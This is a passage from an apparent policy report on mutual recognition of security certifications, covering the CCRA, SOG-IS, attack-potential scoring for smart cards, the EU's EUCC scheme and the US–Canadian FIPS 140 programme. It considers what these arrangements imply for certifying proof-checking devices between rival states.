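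A lower common level still saves a lot of duplicated work. atsec (2012) noted that a recognised certificate spreads the cost of evaluation over a worldwide market, whereas a customer that requires an evaluation outside the arrangement must pay for all of it. Deeper evaluations also keep some value abroad, because a card with a French EAL 5 certificate can enter Canada or Japan as an EAL 2 product without further testing. For printers, switches and most office software, EAL 2 is probably all the assurance a foreign ministry needs.

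An EAL 2 evaluation would not be enough for a proof-checking device in a rival state's data centre, because it requires a product to resist only attackers with basic skills and equipment. CCRA members have not agreed to accept each other's results from the expensive part of the evaluation, in which experts with the design data try to break the device as a government laboratory would.

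## Why do European states accept each other's high-assurance chip certificates?

A smaller group of European states does accept this expensive part of each other's evaluations. When German evaluators with laboratory equipment fail to break a chip, French officials can rely on that finding without asking a French laboratory to try again. The agreement is called SOG-IS, after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security, the European Commission group that approved its first text.

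European states have a practical need to accept each other's certificates. According to the smart-card trade association Eurosmart (2022), EU rules require certified software in the chips of identity documents, usually at EAL 4 plus AVA_VAN.5, the top vulnerability grade. If every government had insisted on its own evaluation, a company selling passport chips across Europe would have had to repeat the same months of attack testing in each country.

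### How one promise became two tiers

The agreement responded to an April 1995 recommendation by the Council of the European Union. The officials approved a first text in November 1997 and replaced it in April 1999 with SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (1999). The second version covered both the Common Criteria and ITSEC, an older set of European criteria.

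In 1999, members promised to recognise every proper certificate from any qualified certification body, at any assurance level. If a member complained about a body and convinced a majority of the management committee, the committee had that body checked. Two thirds of the committee could remove a failing body's qualified status or expel a member. Membership was open to countries of the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), but the committee could later decide how to admit bodies from elsewhere.

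Version 3, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), is narrower. Its eight participants were agencies from France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Finland and Norway. They dropped the clause about other countries and the article on expulsion, and split recognition into two tiers.

In the basic tier, members accept certificates up to EAL 4 for any product, from any certification body that the group has approved. They kept this limit when the CCRA lowered its own in 2014, so a firewall with a Spanish EAL 4 certificate still counted as EAL 4 in Germany.

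Above EAL 4, members recognise a certificate only if the product belongs to a technical domain and the certification body has qualified for that domain. A technical domain is a group of products that require the same specialist attack skills to evaluate. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* lists who had qualified at the start. The French, German, British and Dutch bodies could certify smart cards at the higher levels. Spain's had only the basic status and was applying for more, and the other three signatories had no approved body.

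Under the 1999 text, admitting a new body meant accepting everything it certified, up to the highest level. The split let members admit Spain for ordinary products while its certifiers were still demonstrating their competence on chips, which is probably why the members introduced it. It is also more precise than the CCRA's single limit for everyone.

### The two technical domains

The 2010 text defined one domain, "smart cards and similar devices", for products whose security depends heavily on the hardware. Its examples include trusted platform modules, which are chips that protect a computer's keys, and the digital tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. An attacker can often get hold of such a device and work on it undisturbed, so the device has to detect tampering or be difficult to open. Several companies may also have built its parts at different sites, and evaluators have to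 examine every site.

The members later added a second domain, "hardware devices with security boxes". The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* describes these devices as separate parts on circuit boards inside a physical envelope that resists attack. Examples are payment terminals, smart meters and taxi meters. The definitions of both domains include hardware security modules, which store and use keys for banks and other large organisations. France qualified for both domains up to EAL 7, according to *International Agreements*, a page by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

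### Qualifying for the higher levels

A certification body must have held the basic status for more than a year and issued at least three recognised certificates before it can apply for a domain. It then normally goes through a new shadow certification for that domain.

The management committee can also send experts, normally from countries that have already qualified in the domain, to question the laboratories' staff and see the premises. It can choose a product itself and ask the applicant to search for weaknesses using the group's catalogue of attack methods. Acceptance must be unanimous, and an abstention counts as a failure to agree.

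Unlike a CCRA shadow certification, this procedure can show whether the applicant's experts can break a chip, which good paperwork would not prove. But the committee may skip this test, and the text gives no criteria for when it should.

As in the CCRA, members should reassess each body at least every five years, with the consent of its country. A body with serious faults has six months to correct them, after which the committee can withdraw its status. The committee can also restrict the body to lower levels or fewer domains, so that members can still accept some of its certificates.

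### What makes the results comparable

For smart cards, the 2010 agreement came with seven supporting documents, five of them mandatory. They explain, for example, how to apply the Common Criteria to chips and how to evaluate a card built on an already certified chip. SOG-IS documents also set out the skills a laboratory needs, while atsec's Helmut Kurth found that the CCRA lacked such requirements. For security boxes, *Minimum ITSEF Requirements*, a version from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, requires evaluators to read a microcontroller's source code, write their own software for penetration tests and understand how manufacturers test their chips.

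The public outline of the attack catalogue, in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), describes nine types of attack, including physical changes to the circuit, disturbances that cause errors and attacks on the random number generator. Evaluators must consider all nine, but they agree with the certification body on which ones to try, and ENISA encourages them to look for new ones. They have to get detailed instructions from the certification bodies because the public text doesn't include them.

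Two expert groups supplied much of this material. Slides from the French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI describe the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI), which brought together chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers to make evaluation results comparable. The work on rating attacks later passed to the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), part of SOG-IS. A 2012 presentation at the smart-card conference CARDIS listed deciding "what attacks to try" and "how to interpret results" among JHAS's most important work.

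The EU has since adopted these methods for the certification scheme that succeeds the agreement. ENISA's page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, first published in 2024, lists the final version of the smart-card rating document as applicable from 16 December 2025.

### Rating an attack in points

Almost any chip will fail against an attacker with enough time and money, so evaluators judge whether an attack is too difficult to matter. They score the difficulty on five main factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is "standard", up to €200,000 is "specialised", and anything more expensive is usually "bespoke". A sixth factor applies if the evaluators used special test samples, for example ones with some protections switched off.

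The evaluators score each attack twice, once for identification, which means developing the attack and showing that it succeeds, and once for exploitation, which means repeating it on another sample with written instructions. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chip technology, points out that the general Common Criteria method combines the two. Smart-card experts separate them because a buyer needs to know how easy the attack becomes once somebody publishes the instructions.

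Thiebeauld (2015) gives a sample rating for an attack that extracts a complete encryption key from a secure chip:

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical | 6 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
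| Total | | 17 | | 9 |

The attack scores 26 points. In ENISA's table, 16 to 20 points correspond to "basic" resistance, 21 to 24 to "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 to "moderate" and 31 or more to "high". If this were the lowest-scoring attack that worked, the chip would have moderate resistance and could not get AVA_VAN.5, which requires high resistance.

Small changes in the assumptions can move a chip to a different grade. If the attack needed bespoke equipment in both phases, the total would rise by four points to 30, one point short of high. If repeating the attack also took several days instead of less than one, the total would reach 31 and the attack would no longer count against the chip.

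The score also depends on how strictly the maker protects its design documents. Design knowledge counts as "critical", worth six points, if it is kept in well-protected premises and only people with a strict need to know can see it. If the protection were slightly less strict, the knowledge would count as "sensitive", worth four points. The original attack would then score 24, and a physically identical chip would drop to enhanced-basic.

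Evaluators often estimate the exploitation score without repeating the whole attack. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, so evaluators sometimes have to work out from partial results how long an attack would take. The maker can challenge their figures, and if the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides. Scoring still depends on expert judgement, but the points split that judgement into smaller questions that another country's experts can check.

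Scores also fall over time, because certification bodies stop giving points for the effort of inventing an attack once it is well established. A chip that passed in one year can therefore fail the same grade a few years later.

A chip can receive a certificate even if an attack rated at 31 points or more succeeds against it, and the table does not distinguish between 31 points and 45. A government laboratory with several expensive machines and a year to work could probably carry out many attacks in that range. Even the highest European grade therefore gives little assurance that a proof-checking chip would withstand an attack by a state.

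### One chip in France and in Japan

BSI certified Infineon's security controller at EAL 6 in July 2025. Under SOG-IS, French officials accept the whole result, including the finding that the evaluators knew of no working attack rated below 31 points.

Japan and the United States have agreed under the CCRA to recognise the certificate only up to EAL 2, which requires resistance to attacks of up to basic potential, a grade that starts at 16 points. The chip is just as hard to break in Japan, but Japan has agreed to accept only about half of the evidence of its resistance, measured in points.

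Japanese experts know the method well. Japan's certification programme publishes the SOG-IS rating document, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), on its website. Common Criteria (2013) had already issued a version of the method, edited by BSI, as a supporting document for all CCRA members. A Japanese ministry could read the German public report and trust the chip at EAL 6, but it would have to make that decision itself.

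The maker's nationality doesn't matter under either arrangement. For example, sec-certs lists a family of smart-card chips made by the Chinese company Datang Microelectronics, tested by the Dutch laboratory Brightsight and certified in Norway at EAL 5 with AVA_VAN.5. The entry names both SOG-IS and the CCRA, but a buyer can't tell from this how much each government accepts. The CCRA limit is again EAL 2, while recognition above EAL 4 under SOG-IS depends on whether Norway's certification body had qualified for smart cards, which it had not in 2010.

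### Method, experts or political alliance?

States need a common method for rating attacks so that they can compare results, but a common method alone does not explain the success of SOG-IS. Japan has had the European rating documents for years, and the Common Criteria website carries the 2024 edition of the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*. The CCRA has had its own version of the method since at least 2007, yet its members lowered their limit for mutual recognition to EAL 2 in 2014.

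Political alliance does not explain it either. Spain, Sweden, Finland and Norway all signed the 2010 agreement, but the other members did not then accept high-level chip certificates from any of them. Sweden and Finland were in the EU but outside NATO, while Norway was in NATO but outside the EU. If friendly relations had been enough, the members would not have needed a separate qualification for chips.

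The expert groups probably contribute most to states' trust in each other's certificates. They give participating states knowledge that a state cannot get just by downloading the documents. Their members discuss new attacks before the details are public and learn which laboratories are good at which attacks. Certification bodies also keep worked examples that help a laboratory in one country score an attack the way laboratories elsewhere would.

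Alliance still determines who may take part. Only EU and EFTA countries can join SOG-IS, so Japan could not qualify even if its laboratories were better than Germany's. This makes it hard to tell how much of the trust comes from shared expertise and how much from shared politics. Letting a non-European certification body take the same tests would help separate the two, but the 2010 agreement rules it out.

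Political trust also lets states share attack methods. If German experts explain a new attack to French colleagues, both countries can certify better chips. If the United States explained one to China, Chinese engineers could use it against American hardware. Rival states could easily adopt a common points table for certifying proof-checking devices, but they would have a strong reason to keep their best attacks out of the catalogue.

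### France and Germany recognise quick evaluations

ANSSI and BSI have a separate agreement for cheaper evaluations with a fixed time budget. ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022) covers the French CSPN certificate and its German counterpart, BSZ. An evaluation takes 25 person-days by default, plus ten if the product relies on cryptography for essential security functions. Evaluators still try to break the product, but at first they only had to consider attackers at a level equivalent to AVA_VAN.3, two grades below the level for passport chips. The maker cannot fix bugs during the evaluation.

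The two agencies signed this agreement in June 2022 for a two-year trial period. Neither required a shadow certification of the other, presumably because they had known each other's work through SOG-IS for over a decade. They also recognised certificates from the previous three years that did not fully meet the new requirements.

The second version of ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2024) replaced the loose description of the evaluation with a common European standard, EN 17640. It also lets France and Germany adopt application notes. Once both have accepted a note, they recognise new certificates only if the evaluators followed it. The two countries had planned to consider peer review and new members at the time of this version, but its articles include no peer review and they are still the only members.

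Even ANSSI and BSI kept a broad exception. Either can refuse a certificate if one of them requires a national method for that kind of product, though each must publish a list of such methods. The agreement again ran for only two years, and the two agencies aimed to make it permanent if it worked well. They can rely on such a light arrangement because they already share laboratory standards and meet regularly. They also risk less by trusting each other on products that need only a few weeks of testing.

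## What changed when the European Union replaced national schemes with its own?

France and Germany accept each other's certificates because their experts have worked together for years. Since February 2025, EU law has extended this acceptance to all 27 member states, including some that had never certified a product. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the single scheme, known as EUCC. Evaluators still use the Common Criteria and, for chips, the attack methods developed under SOG-IS. But private companies can now issue certificates, and member states have much less say over who may issue them in other member states.

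Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, European certification schemes replace national ones. Before that, some states recognised each other's certificates but many did not, as ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) explains. Seventeen member states were already using the Common Criteria, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*.

### Two levels and private certifiers

Certification bodies issue EU certificates at two levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN.3 to 5. The Cybersecurity Act also has a "basic" level, but the scheme's drafters left it out after what ENISA's Philippe Blot recalls as "intense discussions" about how to match the Act's levels to the Common Criteria. Makers cannot certify their own products at either level.

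The level "high" can cover both a passport chip at AVA_VAN.5 and a product tested only against the weaker attackers that France and Germany consider in their quick evaluations. Buyers therefore still need to check the AVA_VAN grade, which appears next to the level on the scheme's label.

To be certified at the top two grades, a product normally has to belong to a technical domain, such as smart cards, or follow a protection profile listed in the regulation. Other products can be certified at these grades only in exceptional cases, and the national authority must first approve the evaluation method. A proof-checking device would face these restrictions unless it fitted an existing domain.

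Certification bodies and laboratories need only accreditation for the "substantial" level. For "high", they also need authorisation from the national cybersecurity certification authority, which supervises the scheme in each country. The authority interviews their staff and reviews at least one pilot case. A laboratory has to show that it can test whether products resist attackers with significant skills and resources.

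National authorities are formally responsible for issuing certificates at the "high" level, but they can let another body do it, either by approving each certificate or through a general delegation. Christin Hartung-Kümmerling, who heads the BSI division that authorises certification bodies, told ENISA that countries apply slightly different versions of both models. She expects this to make it harder for countries to review each other's work.

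Private companies already issue certificates at both levels. *EUCC Certificates* (2025), from the Dutch company TrustCB, lists "high" certificates from August 2025 for NXP smart-card products tested at AVA_VAN.5. atsec, whose laboratories worked under several national schemes, now has a certification body too. That body issued its first EU certificate for a file-erasing program at EAL 2, according to atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate*.

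The EU scheme does not remove the commercial pressure that worried the CCRA's Management Committee in 2006, but it has some safeguards. Laboratories and certification bodies must work independently of each other, and each national authority must check at least 4 per cent of certificates a year, chosen according to risk. In a country with 25 certificates, that could mean checking one product a year, so the safeguard depends heavily on how well the authority chooses.

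### Who decides that a certifier is competent?

Under the EU scheme, each government decides whether a new certification body in its country can certify chips at the highest levels, whereas SOG-IS required all its members to agree.

| | SOG-IS | EU scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who recognises the certificates | The signatories, above EAL 4 only for technical domains | All member states, at both levels |
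| Who admits a new body at the top level | All members, unanimously | The authority of its own country |
| Regular reassessment | Every five years, with the country's consent | Every five years, compulsory for bodies at "high" |
| What happens to a failing body | The members can withdraw or restrict its status | The members can publish a negative opinion, but its own authority decides |

Other countries can examine a certification body once it is working. In a peer assessment, a visiting team reads the body's procedures and inspects its premises. If the assessment covers a technical domain, the team also visits the laboratory and questions its evaluators about attack methods. The report goes to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, in which the member states are represented. The group can set a deadline for correcting faults and publish a negative opinion if the body misses it.

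However, only the home authority, not the group, can withdraw the body's authorisation, and until it does, the other states presumably have to keep accepting the body's certificates. If a government protected a failing body, the Commission could take that government to the EU's Court of Justice. Neither the CCRA nor SOG-IS offers this remedy, but it would probably take years.

The EU scheme uses essentially the same test methods as SOG-IS, and Pierre-Jean Verrando, who runs an industry association that helps maintain it, told ENISA that from a policy perspective there was "no real difference" between the two. But the basis of trust has changed a lot. SOG-IS members relied on a few certification bodies that they had all agreed to accept, while EU members rely on each government to supervise its own certifiers properly. They can do this because they share a court and a legislature, and because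 few of them expect another member to sabotage their security. Two rival states that adopted the same rulebook for proof-checking devices would have neither advantage.

### The last national certificates

The regulation entered into force on 27 February 2024 and has applied in full since 27 February 2025. On that date, Article 49 ended national schemes for the products that the EU scheme covers. However, a certification body could still issue a national certificate if the process had begun by 27 February 2025 and finished by 27 February 2026. Thales says the transition ended in January 2026, but the dates in the regulation put the end in late February.

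BSI certified Infineon's security controller under national rules in July 2025, so it must have used this exception. The certificate is valid until 2030, but BSI cannot replace it with another national one. If Infineon asks for a review and needs a new certificate, it will get an EU certificate. An amendment in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, makes this switch easier. If the review takes place within two years of the original certificate, the evaluators can apply an older version of the Common Criteria.

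### What is left of SOG-IS

SOG-IS has little use under these rules. Its members wrote it to recognise certificates from national schemes, and since February 2026 its EU members have been unable to issue such certificates for products covered by the EU scheme. Nobody appears to have formally ended the agreement. It presumably still matters for older certificates, the last of which would expire in early 2031 if they have the usual five-year limit.

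The SOG-IS evaluation methods remained in use because the Commission listed the documents in the regulation's annexes. Eurosmart (2023) had warned that this would make updates very complex, since listing a new version means amending the regulation. The warning was at least partly justified, as ENISA now recommends that laboratories use the latest endorsed versions of the attack-rating documents even before they formally apply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) updated the list in December 2025.

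The same amendment allows certification bodies to certify a whole series of related products together. It also requires ENISA to publish each product's security target in English, which should help foreign buyers find the conditions of use.

TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* explains that makers can still use one audit of a production site to support several product certificates. TrustCB has set up its own site certification programme, based on the earlier Dutch one.

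Norway's position is less clear, because it signed the SOG-IS agreement but is not an EU member. ENISA includes the EFTA countries among those that recognise EU certificates, so Norway should still accept a French certificate. Whether France would accept a new Norwegian certificate, as it could under SOG-IS, is unclear. The Commission marked the regulation as relevant to the European Economic Area, through which Norway adopts much EU law, so Norway's certification body would probably join the scheme that way. Britain, another signatory, is now outside both the EU and EFTA, and would need an agreement with the EU if it started issuing certificates again.

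### The conflict with the Common Criteria arrangement

The EU scheme allows several certification bodies in one country, including purely commercial ones, which conflicted with the CCRA's rules against both. For example, FMV used to issue Sweden's certificates, but it told ENISA that it has no plans to certify products under the EU scheme and will leave this to the market. Cyprus has also chosen to supervise the scheme without a certification body of its own. Germany and France kept their public certification bodies.

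In 2023 a Commission draft, which Eurosmart quoted in its comments, called on member states to leave the CCRA for everything the new scheme would cover. Eurosmart, whose members sell chips worldwide, called this a critical issue and wanted governments to stay in the CCRA until the EU had an equivalent agreement with other countries. It also warned that ending national schemes all at once could damage makers' trust in the Common Criteria.

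The Commission removed that sentence from the final text. Recital 29 instead allows member states to continue existing arrangements with other countries "for a limited period". But recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves. No article sets the length of this period, so makers do not know how long they can rely on those arrangements.

Figures from atsec's *One year of EUCC* give an idea of what the industry could have lost. atsec had completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes, and 52 of the products were on NIAP's list of compliant products in the United States. Of those 52, 33 came from the roughly 90 evaluations atsec had done under Sweden's scheme. This is one company's count, but it suggests that many makers went to Sweden at least partly to reach American buyers.

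### How a private certificate gets the CCRA mark

The CCRA's Management Committee settled the conflict in March 2025 with a procedure that lets the two systems coexist. If a public body that is already an authorising participant, such as BSI, issues an EU certificate, the other members recognise it as before. Certificates from private bodies need an additional government check.

Sweden depends on this second route because its public certification body, CSEC, has stopped issuing certificates. CSEC, an office within FMV, now decides which EU certificates may carry the CCRA mark. Its *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) describes the procedure. Suppose a Swedish company makes a network encryption device and wants to sell it in Canada.

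First, the private certification body and the laboratory each need a CCRA licence as well as their EU accreditation. They apply to FMV, pay a fee and submit their quality and security manuals, along with the certificate and full technical report from a pilot case. FMV assesses their methods, staff and security, and lets them comment before it decides.

The certification body then applies for the mark on this product. At the start of the evaluation, CSEC can review the draft security target and the work plan, and confirm that the body may continue under CCRA rules. Later it reviews the laboratory's technical reports, the certification report and the draft certificate, and requires a statement that all open problems have been resolved. If CSEC is satisfied, it approves the mark and publishes the certificate on the Common Criteria website.

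The company can also leave all of this until the end, or even ask for the mark after obtaining its EU certificate, in which case the certification body reissues the certificate with the mark. CSEC can refuse the mark, and the certification body can appeal, but a refusal does not affect the EU certificate. A German ministry would then still have to treat the device as certified, while Canada would not be committed to recognising the certificate. The ministry might not notice the refusal, because the mark would also be missing if the company had never applied for it.

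The mark does not extend what CCRA members have agreed to recognise, so the usual limits on assurance levels would still apply in Canada.

CCRA members will keep checking the system through periodic assessments. When they next assess Sweden, they may review at least one certificate from each licensed private body, interview its certifiers and visit its offices. CSEC expects the members to adapt their assessment procedures, which they wrote for countries with a single certification body.

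The settlement keeps the CCRA's principle that governments trust other governments, because a Swedish official still reads the evidence before Canada accepts the result. The drawback is that two offices now review the same evaluation. For proof-checking devices, each group of states could similarly run its own certification scheme, and a second mark could show that a device had also passed the other group's checks. But in the CCRA procedure, an official in the country that issued the certificate does the extra check, and rival states would want their own officials to do it.

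### Agreements with countries outside the Union

ENISA describes the mark as a short-term solution. Under Article 44, the regulation's long-term solution is a mutual recognition agreement between the Union and another country or group of countries. National agencies made such arrangements under SOG-IS and the CCRA, but the Union would negotiate these agreements for all 27 members.

The other country has to meet more conditions than a CCRA member does. It needs a public authority that is independent of the bodies it supervises and can investigate and penalize them. It also needs an independent accreditation body, procedures for handling newly discovered vulnerabilities, and an effective legal remedy for people who complain. It must be willing to work with the EU's certification group towards the same interpretation of the criteria. For certificates at "high", it also needs a public certification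 authority with equivalent procedures and a joint mechanism equivalent to peer assessment.

Some CCRA members would probably have to change their laws to meet these conditions. The CCRA gives companies no legal remedy, for example, and an office that both certifies products and supervises the system might need to separate the two tasks. BSI, which does both, has a separate supervisory section with about 20 employees. The conditions also concern only institutions, so an applicant could satisfy them on paper without showing its government would certify honestly. The joint mechanism for "high" certificates comes closest to testing that honesty.

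ENISA states in its current guidance that mutual recognition with countries outside the EU "has not yet been established". EU members that belong to the CCRA still accept certificates from countries such as Japan under the old terms. A German ministry can therefore buy a printer with a Japanese certificate, but that certificate does not count as an EU certificate where EU law requires one.

This difference may matter more because of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security requirements for digital products sold in the Union. The Commission and ENISA are working out how an EU certificate could serve as evidence that a product complies. If they succeed, a company with a Japanese certificate might have to prove compliance another way.

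### Certificates so far and the proposed revision

The French agency ANSSI issued the first two EU certificates about six weeks after the scheme started, one of them for a Thales card used in digital tachographs. By 24 August 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 74, far fewer than the 411 new Common Criteria certificates issued worldwide in 2021. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU scheme, because makers could still finish national evaluations during its first year. Neither ENISA nor the CCRA appears to publish how many EU certificates also carry the CCRA mark, so it is hard to tell how well the settlement works in practice.

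Officials and industry both expected slow growth. In late 2025 Verrando thought significant uptake was still to come, and the Swedish authority described the market as limited. Both expected the Cyber Resilience Act to increase demand. The scheme would then be less voluntary in practice, because companies would seek certificates to keep selling in the EU as well as to win government contracts.

The Commission has proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act with a new law, known as the Cybersecurity Act 2. *Küberturvalisuse eelnõude pakett*, a letter from Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei), gives the proposal's full title. The new law would repeal the 2019 Act and set new rules for ENISA, the certification framework and the security of technology supply chains. A Commission official was still presenting it as a proposal on 5 May 2026, according to ENISA's *Documents*.

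Comments by the people who run the current system suggest what they want from the revision. The Commission's Camille Dornier told ENISA that the revision should make the certification framework more efficient and effective. Blot complained that the 2019 Act underrates the work of maintaining a scheme after its adoption. He would also like the revision to allow certification of whole organisations and systems, which could suit a data centre better than certifying each device inside it.

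Adding supply chains may matter more for mutual recognition. Testing whether a chip resists attack doesn't settle whether a government should depend on the country that makes it. If EU lawmakers add rules on that question, a product with a valid certificate could still be rejected because of where it comes from. If the 2019 Act is repealed, the existing scheme will lose its legal basis unless the final text carries it over or the Commission adopts it again.

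## Is FIPS 140 validation a form of mutual recognition?

The European Union has one rulebook and many certification bodies. The United States and Canada share the certification body as well. One programme reviews products for both governments and issues a single certificate, so neither country has a certificate of its own for the other to recognise. It covers cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data, sign messages and store keys, and tests them against an American standard called FIPS 140. (FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standards.)

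FIPS 140 validation is a joint programme of Canada and the United States rather than a form of mutual recognition. Buyers in many other countries ask for a FIPS 140 certificate, but no treaty obliges their governments to accept one, and those governments have no vote in the programme.

### Two governments, one office

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (CMVP) describes a joint effort between NIST, the US standards institute, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals-intelligence agency. "Validation" in the CMVP corresponds to "certification" in other programmes. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require encryption. Both governments consider unvalidated encryption to give no protection, so officials should treat the data as if anyone could read it.

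Canada and the US share the reviewing, but the US runs most of the programme. NIST publishes the standard, collects the fees and keeps the public list of certificates. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security refers companies that want to become testing laboratories to the US accreditation programme, NVLAP.

### What the programme examines

A cryptographic module can be a chip, a sealed box or software. FIPS 140 sets requirements in 11 areas of a module's design and rates the module on four levels. Level 1 requires no physical protection beyond that of ordinary commercial parts, so software can qualify. Level 2 also requires tamper evidence, such as a seal that shows if somebody has opened the case, and requires users to log in under a defined role, according to the encryption company WinMagic (2026). According to *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021), a level 3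 module should have a high probability of detecting and responding to physical intrusion, while a level 4 module needs a complete protective envelope that is meant to detect every attempt, so it suits unguarded places. Level 4 comes closest to the enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips.

The overall level can hide differences between areas. For example, Apple has submitted a key store whose name lists level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. The Canadian centre advises buyers that the overall rating may not be the most important one.

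These levels describe the protections a module must have, whereas the European points table estimates how much effort it takes to break a chip. A FIPS certificate confirms that a module meets a fixed list of requirements. This makes review easier for a central office, which can compare the laboratory's evidence with the list, but it gives buyers less information about how well the module would resist an inventive attacker.

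The cryptographic module for the programming language Go shows the order of the steps in validation. Its maintainer, Geomys, reported in February 2026 that NIST had issued a certificate for the module's algorithms. Every module must first go through algorithm testing, a separate programme that compares the module's outputs with known correct values. Go's algorithm certificate has 3,366 rows listing combinations of algorithm and operating environment. Geomys had also finished the functional tests, but it could not submit the module because it was still waiting for a third certificate, for the module's source of randomness.

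An independent laboratory with NVLAP accreditation tests each module and sends a report to the CMVP. Lawlor (2025) counted 23 laboratories worldwide, including some that makers run themselves. CMVP reviewers study the report, send comments to the laboratory and issue the certificate when they have no more questions. NIST lists the Go module at level 1, with physical security not applicable, and gives an expiry date of 12 November 2031. Certificates normally last five years, so the module must have passed in November 2026, nine months after Geomys reported that it was waiting.

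### Why the certificate travels without a treaty

Companies that want to sell encryption to the US government need the certificate anyway, and buyers elsewhere can look it up for free on NIST's website. *Kingston gains FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for IronKey USBs*, a January 2026 article from the New Zealand news site FutureFive, reports that organisations often write the standard into their purchasing requirements. Lawlor says that evaluators can reuse FIPS results in Common Criteria evaluations.

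The programme also accepts modules from any country. NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules on 30 November 2026. Their makers included Samsung and SK hynix from South Korea, Toshiba and Kioxia from Japan, Utimaco from Germany, Securosys from Switzerland and Alibaba Cloud from China.

Passing validation does not guarantee access to the American market. After Congress barred federal agencies from doing business with certain named companies, NIST warned in a November 2018 notice, listed in its *Archived Notices*, that a validated product could still be illegal for an agency to buy. NIST promised to keep validating modules from any company that completed the tests. Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance camera maker that Congress had named, had a module in the queue in November 2026, presumably because it wants the certificate for customers elsewhere.

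*FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) cites a sales engineer at a large maker of hardware security modules, who said that over 90 per cent of customers who buy the validated version switch off the mode that the certificate covers. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that many organisations want the certificate more to satisfy an auditor than for the protection it describes.

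### One international standard and several national lists

The current version, FIPS 140-3, should make certificates easier to share. *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the security company Keyfactor, describes the standard as aligned with two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, and ISO/IEC 24759 explains how laboratories test modules against those requirements. A laboratory in Tokyo and one in Virginia can therefore use much the same test plan.

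National programmes do not test against the same algorithms, however, because the international standards leave that choice to the "validation authority", the body that runs each country's programme. *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods* announces the lists that NIST issues as updates to ISO/IEC 24759. NIST moved these lists to web pages so that it could change them quickly when it publishes or withdraws a standard.

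Japan and South Korea both have programmes that use ISO/IEC 19790. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, runs the Japanese one, and the National Intelligence Service oversees the Korean one. Japan has approved Camellia, a cipher from Mitsubishi Electric and the telephone company NTT, and South Korea has approved the domestic ciphers ARIA and SEED. NIST has approved none of the three, so a Korean module that relies on ARIA would need a NIST-approved cipher and a separate application to pass in North America. China has gone further with its own algorithms.

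A state has reasons to keep its own list of approved algorithms even if it trusts the tests. A hidden weakness in an approved algorithm would affect every module that uses it, however carefully the laboratories worked. Validated modules have shipped with a weakened random-number generator that NIST had approved. Using domestic ciphers also supports a country's own industry. The shared standard saves laboratories work, but a government that wants its own algorithms also needs its own validation body to enforce them.

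### More than a decade of queues

Because a single office reviews every module, its delays affect all makers and buyers. SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue*, an undated post by an encryption vendor, describes the queue after a two-week US government shutdown, presumably the one in October 2013. Modules submitted in January were still in the last stage that autumn, about ten months later, and over the previous six months new modules had arrived 50 per cent faster than the office could process them. The shutdown then halted the work, even though the programme has a Canadian partner.

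In late 2020 NIST's website still reported a "significant backlog". By 2024 some modules faced a wait of months or possibly years, according to atsec. That June, NIST began offering interim validations, which last two years instead of five, to modules submitted before the start of the year. atsec's *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024) says they carry reduced assurance because reviewers examine the submissions less rigorously. The programme had processed more than 147 interim validations by the time of atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025*, a report on the industry's annual conference, and NIST says they have greatly sped up its work. Foreign buyers who rely on these certificates had no part in the decision to accept a lighter review.

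Most of the delay came from waiting for a reviewer. The sec-certs database also follows individual modules through NIST's list. The table combines sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module with the sec-certs entry for an Amazon server component. Both modules joined the list by June 2025 and finished within about a year.

| Stage | Intel module | Amazon module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 250 days | 329 days |
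| With the reviewers | 51 days | 39 days |
| With the laboratory, answering comments | 40 days | 9 days |
| Total | 341 days | 377 days |

Lawlor similarly estimated that a typical level 1 validation takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) gives an average of 12 to 18 months.

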